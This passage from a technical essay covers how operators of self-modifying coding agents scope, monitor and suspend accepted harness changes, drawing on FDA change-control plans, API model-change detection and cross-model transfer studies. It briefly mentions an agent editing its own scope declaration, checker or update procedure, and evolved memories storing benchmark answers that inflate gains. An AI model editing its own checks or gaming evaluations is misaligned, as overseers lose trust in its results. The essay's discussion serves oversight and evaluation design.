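| Also data pipelines, up to 30% of the work | 200 pipeline tasks on each model, with and without the rule; the checker inspects the output data | 800 |
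| Also write access to a staging database | All four combinations of model and task type again, with this access; the checker compares the database before and after each run | 1,600 |

The total doubles at every step, reaching 3,200 runs, because the operators test each new condition in combination with all the earlier ones. They could use fewer runs by testing Model B only on repairs and testing pipelines only with Model A. But Model B might accept a weak pipeline test that Model A would flag, and the smaller design would miss this. Under that design, the operators should record Model B on pipelines as NOT RUN. Production stays outside the scope at every step because staging is only a copy of it.

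The 30% limit on pipelines has to come from somewhere. Suppose the rule gains 9 points on repairs and loses 3 on pipelines. If pipelines make up a share w of the work, the average gain is:

gain = 9(1 − w) − 3w = 9 − 12w

When pipelines make up 30% of tasks, the gain is 5.4 points, and it falls to zero when they make up 75%. The total variation distance between the original mix and the new one is 0.3, so the worst-case deduction described earlier would be 60 points, too large to guarantee any gain. Measuring each kind of task separately gives a much more useful limit, provided that the gain within each kind stays about the same. Here, though, the operators would do better to switch the rule off for pipelines than to accept a known loss on them because the gains on repairs outweigh it.

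A wider scope usually requires a weaker claim. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, an operator could declare a gain of about 30 points for the original model alone, but only about 10 points on each model if the declaration covered all three that were tested. To extend the claim to untested models, the operator has to assume that the next model will resemble those three.

Adding Model B also doesn't cover patches to Model A, because neither set of results includes a patched version. To cover patches, operators could run the paired test on several past versions of Model A. If the gain hardly varied, they would have some reason to expect it to survive the next patch, and they could declare the whole series while marking future versions as assumed, not tested. The same applies to an entry such as "file editor 1.8 and its bug fixes". With tested and assumed versions labeled separately,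 anyone investigating a later failure can see which assumptions to check first.

An acceptance can cover a wider range of changes in some fields than in others. Tool patches are frequent and mostly harmless, so covering many of them saves a lot of testing at modest risk. The range for permissions should stay narrow because they change less often, somebody usually has to grant them deliberately, and a mistake can destroy data.

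### Rules that approve changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar choice. Requiring approval for every update to an AI device slows improvements, but with no such requirement, the original evidence may soon no longer apply to the device in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Under section 360e-4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a change that is consistent with an approved plan doesn't need a new application. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the planned changes. Operators of agents also benefit from a sound baseline, because they can switch off a suspended change only if the agent can work without it.

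FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. The current, final version of this nonbinding guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts. The 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, but adds that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set. Operators face the same trade-off between breadth and testing when they choose a scope. If a change fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and doesn't release the change.

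One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses images of skin lesions. Its plan allows new smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet minimum specifications and the software passes the planned performance tests on them. Two phones qualify, but a thermographic camera, which the plan doesn't mention, needs a new submission. The plan defines permitted equipment by what it can do rather than by listing products, and the same approach would work for many of an agent's tools. Models are harder to specify this way, since no short specification predicts whether one will stop work too early. Operators could measure that tendency directly and limit the rule's declared scope to models that often try to finish without running the tests. The rule would then still have something to correct, but its corrections might no longer help.

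Another example is software that detects when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it as planned and finds that it can now also predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Likewise, an unexpectedly good result in an agent's tests is a reason to design a new test before widening the claim.

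To guard against gradual decline, the FDA's 2024 text also recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Under the statute, manufacturers that seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. The FDA's guidance allows an updated version once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. Liu and colleagues recommend a fixed reference for a similar reason. If each update may lose up to 2 points relative to the previous version, five updates that each lose 1 point would all pass, even though together they lose 5 points.

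Operators could borrow from these plans by adding planned changes to a declaration. For example, before moving to a patched version of Model A, they would run a paired test designed in advance and keep the rule only if it reached a stated gain. They would reuse the test procedure and pass mark for the patched model, but not the old result. This makes a narrow scope more practical, because operators already know which test to run after a suspension.

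The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system (Article 43(4)). A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

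The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Article 96* of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June, according to the think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026). Until they are issued, providers have little official guidance on how precisely they must describe a change for it to count as determined in advance.

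### Where the comparison breaks down

Both sets of rules mainly cover changes that a manufacturer or provider makes to its own product. But the conditions around a self-modifying agent often change from outside, for example when a model provider retires a version or a colleague grants the agent a new credential. The operators may learn of these changes only if they monitor the declared conditions.

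Self-modifications are also hard to describe before they exist. The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them, but it still asks manufacturers to specify the changes and keep them within one intended use. The Darwin Gödel Machine could propose almost any new feature for its own code. Operators of such a system can decide in advance which files it may edit and which tests an edit must pass, but they can't list the edits. A general-purpose agent may not have an intended use narrow enough to serve as a boundary.

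Regulators also differ in that they mainly want to know whether the whole device remains safe and effective, or whether the whole system still complies with the law. An agent can easily pass that kind of check after a model upgrade while an old self-written rule does nothing or causes a small loss. An operator who relied only on the whole-system check would keep the rule, because the check doesn't isolate the contribution of one change, as acceptance evidence must.

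The FDA expects a device manufacturer to make a new submission for most revisions to its approved plan, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan risks legal action. Usually no comparable authority enforces a scope declaration, and an agent that can edit its own harness may also be able to edit the declaration or the code that checks it. Operators should therefore keep both where the agent has no write access. Pu and colleagues point out that when an agent's improvement mechanism changes, the evaluations and safeguards that govern later updates need reassessment. So if the agent can alter the procedure by which it proposes and accepts changes, the declaration also needs a field for the version of that procedure.

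## Detecting a shift and suspending the acceptance

Every time the agent starts, software can check many entries in a scope declaration by comparing the current harness build, tool versions and decoding settings with the recorded values. These checks are exact. Operators who run the model on their own machines can check the model just as exactly by computing a hash of its weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

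Operators can also compare permissions exactly, but they have to compare what the agent's credentials allow it to do, not just which credentials it holds. If an administrator gives a database role the right to delete rows, every agent that uses the role can then delete them, although nothing in the agent's own configuration changes. The check therefore has to query the database itself.

Exact comparison fails when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the operators see only its name.

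### A model that changes behind the same name

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this case to argue that a model name only directs a request to a service. The provider can change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, software or hardware without changing the name.

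Some OpenAI responses include a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced the response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as an exact check on the configuration. Between March and May 2026, they sent one prompt with fixed settings to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each. Four of the names carried dates and were each supposed to refer to a single fixed version, yet each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. An operator who suspended acceptances at every new code would almost never have a valid acceptance.

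The codes don't show that the models kept changing, since new hardware might also produce a new code. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored the outputs of 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) during 2025 and detected no changes. One of these endpoints served the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which returned 129 codes in the later study. The two studies cover different periods, but they suggest that many new codes accompany changes with little effect on the output.

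Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the same short prompt and watched for a change in the responses. Responses vary even when the model stays the same, so the monitor has to compare distributions rather than single answers. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and requested one token (a word or piece of a word), along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favours each one. They then compared the averages from consecutive 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

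In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, meaning it would give an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. They couldn't confirm what had happened. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

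Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the output. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token to the same prompt, and a slight change to its weights usually leaves that token unchanged. But on some prompts two tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect on nearly all tied prompts and ever harder on all others.

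If two tokens are equally likely, three samples all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so one small check on one prompt proves little. The researchers took three samples on each of five prompts and reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. The AUC was 0.87 for models altered by a single step of further training. They found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. During 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they identified eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had been redirected to a different one with 14 billion.

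A larger set of prompts can detect changes beyond the first token. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that makes 800 short requests per check. It shuffles the old and new responses together many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and it accumulates evidence across checks. In controlled tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and reduced numerical precision at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

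On real endpoints, their monitor flagged one provider's copy of the model Kimi K2 at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint never triggered an alarm. Another provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed the model. An endpoint that varies constantly also needs a different response from one that changes once a year.

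A gateway might also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If it does so on 10% of requests, a check of 15 requests has a 21% chance of never reaching the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used 250 requests and clearly separated honest service from full substitution across 240 pairings of 16 models. Dilution leaves weaker evidence because most responses still come from the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested for 10% substitution and had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on any unaltered endpoint. At that rate, an operator who ran independent daily checks would still get about 25 false alarms a year, so it makes sense to require repeated evidence before suspending an acceptance.

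An alarm is stronger evidence that a model has changed than the lack of one is that it hasn't. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in their log-probability study that a provider that made a model finish its answers sooner at busy times might leave the first token unchanged. For a coding agent with a rule against finishing too early, that could be the most important change. A provider could also recognize the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them the same.

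Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger check, cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model on secured hardware and signs each response with a key tied to a particular configuration. This would restore exact comparison, but it requires the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale.

Even a correct alarm gives no evidence about the coding agent's rule. *You've Changed* (2025) concedes that detecting a changed model has limited value in many uses, because the test text isn't specific to the user's task, but argues that detection gives developers a place to start looking. When an alarm persists, operators can mark the declaration's model entry UNKNOWN and suspend the acceptances that rely on it.

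### Outside services that a skill relies on

The skills an agent writes for itself often include facts about the outside world, such as a web address, a package version or the name of a field in a service's reply. These can go out of date while the agent's own files stay unchanged. Checking every such value would produce many irrelevant alarms, because a skill also mentions values it doesn't need.

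*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor that separates operational values, which a skill needs in order to work, from incidental ones. A version number in an installation command is operational, while the same number in a comment is incidental. SkillGuard first searches the skill for 15 kinds of pattern, including web addresses, version constraints and environment variables. A language model then adds assumptions written in ordinary prose and labels each item. SkillGuard discards the incidental items before comparing the rest with a list of known changes or with live sources such as package registries.

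To test it, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs that each match a skill with a possible change:

- 174 pairs contain a harmful change that a language model proposed and that passed later validation.
- 107 contain a real change from a package registry or changelog.
- 599 are controls. In 49 of them nothing changes, in 300 only the formatting does, and in 250 a value changes without affecting how the skill works.

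Human reviewers examined 176 of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but never had to change a label from harmful to harmless or the reverse.

Automated probes that checked values without first sorting them had a false-positive rate of 40% and found only 30% of the harmful changes. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, which suggests a true rate below about 0.6% for cases of this kind. It found 76% of the known changes with the strongest of five language models and 24% with the weakest. An operator who replaced the language model that reads the skills could therefore lose most of SkillGuard's sensitivity without seeing an error.

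The results by type of change add up to 32 detections in 42 cases, so the 76% comes from fewer cases than the size of the benchmark suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 62% to 88%. SkillGuard found all eight changes to web addresses and versions, two of three changes to authentication (how the skill proves its identity to a service) and three of five changes to schemas (how a service structures its data). These groups are too small to give reliable rates. Fan and colleagues plausibly explain the weaker results by noting that a new login method often requires different steps, not just a different value, and that skills often describe schemas only in prose or sample output.

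The researchers also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without giving it a list of known changes. They had already determined that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of those and missed 10. It also flagged two others, which reviewers later judged to be out of date as well. An operator therefore has good reason to suspend a skill that SkillGuard flags, but little reason to trust a skill just because it wasn't flagged.

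A flag also helps with repair if it identifies the failed assumption. A language model fixed 25 of 32 skills in one round when given the exact assumption that had failed, compared with 2 of 20 when given only the fact that the skill was stale. SkillGuard repaired none of the three authentication cases. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one. This doesn't show that the skill works, so operators should treat a repaired skill as a new change.

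Running the skill is the most thorough check. A simulated version caught every change in the comparison, but it assumes a complete working environment. Many skills also write data or send messages, so running them as a test could do damage.

### Drift in the mix of tasks

Tasks have no version number, so operators have to compare a sample of recent tasks with the sample used in the original test. Cai and colleagues provide an estimator for this. The operators sort both samples into categories chosen in advance and calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. The samples will differ somewhat by chance even if the underlying mixes are the same. For m categories, n independent tasks from each side and a probability β of being wrong, the estimator allows for an error of:

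√(m/n) + √(2 ln(2/β)/n)

The first term is an upper bound on the average sampling error, and the second allows for an unusually unrepresentative sample. With 10 categories, 1,000 tasks from each side and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.100 + 0.086, or about 0.19.

That is far wider than a typical gain. The coding agent's rule gained 9 points, and the guaranteed margin in the earlier example was 6. The worst-case deduction is twice the distance, so even if the two samples matched perfectly, the operators could rule out only a drop of more than 37 points. To keep a 6-point margin above zero, they would have to show that the distance is below 0.03, which would take more than 38,000 tasks from each side and an observed difference of almost zero.

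The estimator is more useful as an alarm. If the observed distance is 0.30, operators can be 95% confident that the real distance is at least 0.11, so the mix has almost certainly changed. The estimator's allowance is conservative because it has to hold for every possible mix. With ten equally common categories, two samples of 1,000 from the same mix typically differ by only about 0.05. Operators who only want an alarm can repeatedly shuffle the two samples together, as Leshin and colleagues do with model responses, and use the results to set a lower threshold.

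The estimated distance may also miss an important shift within a category. Cai and colleagues show that it limits the change in an agent's expected reward only if, for every agent being compared, that reward is nearly constant within each category. If the reward can vary by up to ζ within a category, the operators have to add ζ to the distance. Suppose "Python repairs" remains at 70% of the work, but the new repositories have far fewer tests. The estimated distance is zero, although the rule may have lost most of its value. Finer categories would reveal this, but with 100 of them and the same samples, the error allowance rises to about 0.40.

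Collecting more data would narrow the allowance, but it wouldn't solve the more basic problem that none of the monitors for models, services and tasks compares the agent's results with and without a change. The monitors observe the conditions around the agent, so they can raise an alarm but can't certify that a gain persists.

### Which acceptances fall

Which acceptances the operators suspend depends on what has shifted:

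| What shifted | Acceptances to suspend |
|---|---|
| Executor model | All whose declarations don't cover the new version |
| A tool or outside service | Those for changes that use it |
| Permissions | Those for changes that could influence how the agent uses its new access |
| Tasks | Those whose declared mix doesn't include the new one |
| Evaluator | All that relied on the part that changed or proved faulty |
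| Updater | Those for changes it produced under assumptions that no longer hold |

Operators also suspend any later change they tested on top of a suspended one. Suppose the coding agent already had the rule to run the tests when its operators tested a second change, an instruction not to reread edited files. The instruction saved enough time to raise the score from 118 to 124 repairs out of 200. This test compared an agent with both changes to one with only the first, so it provides no evidence about an agent with only the second.

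If the operators switch off the first rule, the agent may finish without running the tests or rereading its work. Even if they leave it on, the second change is in doubt once the agent moves to data pipelines with weak tests, because the tests no longer catch the mistakes that rereading would have caught.

The guarantees of Cai and colleagues depend on the same chain, because each adopted agent becomes the reference for the next test. If the evidence for one step stops holding, the total guaranteed gain no longer holds either, and the later margins describe improvements over an agent whose performance is now unknown. Changes adopted before that step don't lose their support in this way. The operators tested the first rule before the second existed, so switching off the second restores the agent in which the first one worked.

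An agent that adopts its changes one after another tests each on top of all the previous ones, so suspending the first would mean suspending every later one too. Operators can sometimes keep a later change in place by checking the logs of its test. If the first change never acted in any run, with or without the later change, the results would have been the same without the first change. This works for a check that triggers only in certain runs, but not for a standing instruction, which applies in every run.

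Operators need a record of which changes each test included to apply the rule. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of evolving skill libraries, treats records of origin and the ability to undo an edit as part of managing a library, along with admission and maintenance.

A shift in the evaluator (the tests, grader and acceptance rule) can affect more past acceptances than any other shift, because every acceptance depends on it. If operators discover that the grader has been passing incomplete repairs since March, every acceptance it supported since then is in doubt, even for changes that have no tool or task in common. Routinely replacing the grader is less serious, because the old scores remain valid measurements under the old grader. However, they don't support claims about what the new grader measures.

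Replacing the updater, the procedure that proposes and installs changes, affects later acceptances the most. It doesn't by itself invalidate an earlier result from an independent evaluator, but later tests may assume that the updater never sees the held-out tasks, or that it submits only a few candidates at a time. If a new updater breaks either assumption, every acceptance since its installation needs review. Pu and colleagues raise the possibility that the updater can also alter validation, access control, auditing or the procedure for undoing changes. If it can, operators have to recheck those as well.

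### Suspending everything or only what depends on the shift

The simplest policy is to suspend every acceptance after any shift. This requires no map of dependencies, so there is no risk of missing a dependency, but it requires many retests. The earlier example had 20 shifts a year, 12 in the model and eight in the two tools. At that rate, an agent with 30 adopted changes would have 600 suspensions a year. Retesting after each one, at 400 runs per retest, would take 240,000 runs.

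Now suppose that only five of the changes use each tool, and that none of the others was tested on top of those five. Suspending only the changes that depend on the altered tool cuts tool-related suspensions from 240 to 40 a year. The total falls only to 400 suspensions, or 160,000 runs, because each monthly model update still suspends all 30 changes.

Unbrowse, a system that lets agents share skills for using websites, can already suspend a skill when a website function it depends on changes. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes a background process that makes safe, read-only calls to website functions every six hours and compares the structure of each reply with the documented schema. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the system flags only the affected function for another check. Skills with confirmed failures disappear from search results until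 someone verifies them again. The paper's benchmark measures speed, so it doesn't show how many broken skills this process catches. Read-only calls also can't reveal faults in functions that write data.

Suspending by dependency can miss stale acceptances because the dependency map may be incomplete. In the live test of SkillGuard, an operator who suspended only the flagged skills would have left 10 of the 22 stale ones in service, with records that still listed them as supported. An expiry date on every acceptance limits how long such an error can last. It also covers model changes that no monitor detects, though it causes some unnecessary retests.

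Operators can sometimes leave a change on after suspending its acceptance. Suppose the coding agent's rule still gains 9 points if it works on the new model and loses 4 if it has become harmful. If p is the probability that it has become harmful, leaving it on is worth 9(1 − p) − 4p points on average, which is positive when p is below about 69%. In a sandbox, the operators would therefore usually do better to leave the rule on while they retest it, but stop counting it as a proven improvement.

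Operators usually control when an agent receives new permissions. If a permission could allow mistakes that can't be undone, as with write access to production, they can withhold it until they have retested every change that might affect how the agent uses it. For shifts outside their control, a reasonable default is to suspend every acceptance that relied on a changed model or a faulty evaluator and, when a tool changes, to suspend only the acceptances that depend on that tool.

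## When the underlying model changes

A model change can suspend every acceptance of an agent's changes to itself, and retesting takes time. Until retesting is done, operators need some idea of whether old changes usually keep working on a new model. Researchers have tested this by letting a system edit an agent's harness while the agent runs on one model, then freezing the edited harness and running it on a second model. They compare the results with those of the unedited starting harness on the second model.

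Six studies from 2026 report tests of this kind. Five found gains on the new models. The sixth, which tested the most harnesses, found almost no gain on average. All six moved a whole evolved harness, which may contain many accepted changes, so they provide only indirect evidence about any single change.

### Gains that carried over

*Agentic Harness Engineering* describes a system, AHE, that edited an agent's harness over ten rounds while the agent ran on GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The same harness helped three other models more than it helped GPT-5.4 at different effort settings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points over its own baseline, Qwen-3.6-Plus gained 6.3 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gained 5.1, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 at both medium and extra-high effort.

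*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The system builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine's approach and compares runs from several tasks or several agents before it makes an edit. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it raised the success rate on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. The same evolved agent raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0% to 66.7% and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%.

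Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, describe a system that stores diagnoses of past runs along with the harness. Its harness, developed with GPT-5.3-Codex, raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench from 72.2% to 80.6%. It also raised six other models' scores by 3.8 to 23.3 points, with an average gain of 10. MemoHarness adjusts the harness for each new task using similar past cases. The transfer between models therefore included a procedure for tailoring the harness, which may adapt better than a fixed set of edits.

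The smallest of these gains come from *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), where agents edit themselves without seeing benchmark tasks. Each agent reads records of earlier editing sessions and tries to fix whatever made them difficult. One search used GPT-5.6 Sol and another used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and each produced two agents. The researchers then tested each pair with a model from the other family on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 81.7% with the starting agent, and 83.3% and 85.0% with the two agents developed on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.0% with the starting agent, and 79.2% and 76.7% with the two developed on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These gains amount to between two and five extra tasks. Luna did slightly better with the DeepSeek agents than with the two developed on GPT-5.6 Sol, with which it scored 77.5% and 75.0%.

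### Ten harnesses on two new models

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how to improve the optimizer that edits an agent's harness. VERSE lets the optimizer test draft edits before submitting them, and in some versions the optimizer can also rewrite its own tools and instructions. In an appendix, the researchers moved ten evolved harnesses from one small model to two other models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. Some of the harnesses came from VERSE and some from the researchers' own versions of four published methods, including AHE. The researchers evaluated each harness three times on 108 recent GitHub issues that were not used in the evolution.

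Averaged over the ten harnesses, the gain was close to zero. On DeepSeek V3.2, the starting harness scored 28.1%. The ten evolved harnesses averaged 26.5%, and eight of them scored lower than the starting harness. This isn't good evidence of harm, because all ten comparisons use the same measurement of the starting harness. That measurement had a standard error (how much the score would typically vary if the researchers repeated the evaluations) of 2.2 points, so a lucky result for the starting harness could explain the whole 1.6-point deficit.

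Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the model used with ten harnesses that had evolved on Terminal-Bench. On Qwen3-Coder-480B, seven of them scored below the starting harness, and the average fell from 30.0% to 28.1%.

These harnesses had made only small gains on the original model. Those from the four published methods gained 0.6 to 2.5 points on the GitHub issues, and those developed with VERSE gained 2.5 to 4.3. Even if the gains had transferred fully, they would have averaged only about 3 points. The study is therefore strong evidence that small gains can vanish after a model swap, but weaker evidence about gains of 10 points or more.

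### Tool fixes and model-specific fixes

One of the ten harnesses was a clear exception, raising Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on the GitHub issues from 13.9% to 21.0%, the largest gain in the test. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's runs on all 108 tasks with and without the harness.

The harness consisted of a minimal prompt and a code file with three functions. It gave the agent an editor tool, sent increasingly urgent reminders if the agent had not yet edited a file or run the tests, and fixed two common errors in the environment.

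With the starting harness, Qwen never used an editor. It made each file change through the shell with a heredoc, which passes a block of text to a command. Heredocs are fragile because the shell may treat quotation marks, dollar signs and other symbols in the text as instructions. The editor tool avoids this by receiving the new text as a separate argument, which the shell never interprets.

With the evolved harness, the agent solved eight tasks it had previously failed. In all eight, the original run had failed on heredoc quoting before the repair was written to the file. With the new harness, the agent used the editor on all 108 tasks, and its edits went through in those eight. Eight tasks are 7.4% of 108, enough to account for the whole measured gain of 7.1 points. The researchers didn't test the editor without the reminders and the environment fixes, but judging from the logs, the editor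 is the most likely cause of the gain.

VERSE produced a second harness while also rewriting its own procedures, and this harness contained fixes for the small model's behaviour. It scored 12.7% on Qwen, slightly below the starting harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that components transfer when they fix tool errors that many models make, but not when they correct behaviour specific to one model.

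On the original model, the harness with the editor had gained 3.7 points and the one with the behavioural fixes had gained 4.3. The size of a gain doesn't show what kind of problem a change solved, and an operator who chose between them by this acceptance evidence would have picked the harness with the behavioural fixes, which stopped working when the model changed.

The editor did not help in every setting. With DeepSeek V3.2, the same harness scored 29.0%, less than a point above the starting harness and well within the noise. The Terminal-Bench test showed no comparable gain, because the agent there sends one shell command per turn and never passes file edits through shell quoting. A tool fix helps only where the agent would otherwise hit the obstacle. Its advantage over a behavioural fix is that it can help unrelated models, because the obstacle lies partly in the shell.

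The changes that Yang and colleagues found fit this explanation. Their GPT-5.6 agents added tools for replacing an exact piece of text, viewing a range of lines and searching files without filling the context. The DeepSeek search fixed a search tool that had cut the matching text out of long lines. None of these changes depends much on how a particular model behaves. But Yang and colleagues moved each agent as a whole, so their results don't show which tools produced the gains.

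*Agentic Harness Engineering* makes the broader claim that factual structure in a harness transfers across tasks and models, while strategy written as prose does not. Its evidence comes from adding AHE's evolved components to the starting harness one at a time. The memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that intervenes between steps) by 2.2, while the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. But all of these tests used GPT-5.4 at high effort, the original setting, and nobody repeated them on the other models, so they show only which components helped in that setting. The memory, which helped most, also consists of written lessons, so the distinction between structure and prose isn't clear.

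The coding agent's rule that it must run the tests before finishing is mostly a model-specific fix. It may still help a new model, because several models may share the habit it corrects. Operators can check for this by running the new model without the rule on a sample of tasks. The same check works for tool fixes. For example, failed heredocs would have shown up in Qwen's baseline runs before anyone installed the editor.

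### What an average can hide

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a harness that would generalize. Their system, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task or contains code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. They evolved a harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5.4, then ran it unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 500 of the benchmark's tasks, Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.0% to 73.8%.

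That average combines very different results for different code repositories:

| Repository | Tasks | Gain on GPT-5.4 | Gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| django | 231 | +10.8 | +5.6 |
| sympy | 75 | +4.7 | +5.3 |
| sphinx | 44 | +22.8 | −4.5 |
| astropy | 22 | +4.5 | +18.1 |
| pytest | 19 | +15.8 | −10.5 |
| All 500 tasks | 500 | +9.2 | +3.8 |

On pytest and sphinx, the harness had produced two of its largest gains with GPT-5.4, but it made Sonnet's results worse. Sonnet was already much stronger on both with the starting harness. It solved 84.2% of the pytest tasks, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may not need some of the mechanisms that evolved for GPT-5.4. That would explain why Sonnet didn't improve, but for it to do worse, the unneeded mechanisms must also interfere with its work, for instance by using up steps or sending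 the agent back to work it had already finished.

The repository figures are also noisy. The study warns against reading much into the three smallest repositories, which have eight, two and one tasks. Each task had two runs, so a single run can move the score of the two-task repository by 25 points. The warning names only these three, but it applies to pytest and astropy too. The fall on pytest is four fewer successes in 38 runs, and the rise on astropy is eight more in 44. If every run were independent, two batches with the same true success rate would differ by at least this much about a third of the time for pytest and a tenth of the time for astropy. Repeated runs of the same tasks vary somewhat less than that, but a few large differences are likely to appear by chance among twelve repositories.

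The reversal on pytest is therefore a reason for an operator who works mainly on similar code to run a test, but it doesn't establish a loss. That operator can't rely on the overall gain, because django and sympy make up 61% of the benchmark and dominate the average.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the six studies. Gains are in percentage points over the starting harness on the same model.

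| Study | Gain on the original model | Gain on other models | Tasks in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | +7.3 | +5.1 to +10.1 | The 89 tasks used for evolution |
| Liu and colleagues, Mendel Gödel Machine | +10.0 | +16.7 and +30.0 | The 60 tasks used for evolution |
| Huang and colleagues, MemoHarness | +8.4 | +3.8 to +23.3 | 18 held-out tasks |
| Yang and colleagues, SelfSearch | 0 to +5.0 | +1.7 to +4.2 | 120 tasks not used in the search |
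| Zhang and colleagues, HarnessCompass | +8.8 | +3.4 | 450 held-out tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, VERSE | +0.6 to +4.3 | Near zero on average | 108 held-out tasks |

The two studies that tested on the same tasks they used for evolution found substantial gains, while the three that tested on at least 100 fresh tasks found small gains or none. Task reuse is probably the most important difference between these studies, because an evolved harness can store answers as well as methods. In a run without HarnessCompass's restrictions, Zhang and colleagues found memory entries that named individual benchmark tasks, including one that specified which function in the SymPy library to patch first. Any model that reads such an entry gets help with that task, so the gain would carry over to a new model but not to new tasks.

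HarnessCompass provides a rough estimate of the effect, because the researchers tested Sonnet on both kinds of task. The harness gained 8.0 points on the 50 evolution tasks and 3.4 on the other 450. They also ran AHE with GPT-5.4 on the same split, and it gained 9.0 and 3.1 points respectively. The gains on the evolution tasks are uncertain because there are only 50 of them, but both comparisons suggest that testing on those tasks can more than double the apparent gain. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain everything in the Mendel experiments, where another evolved agent also improved on benchmarks outside its evolution set.

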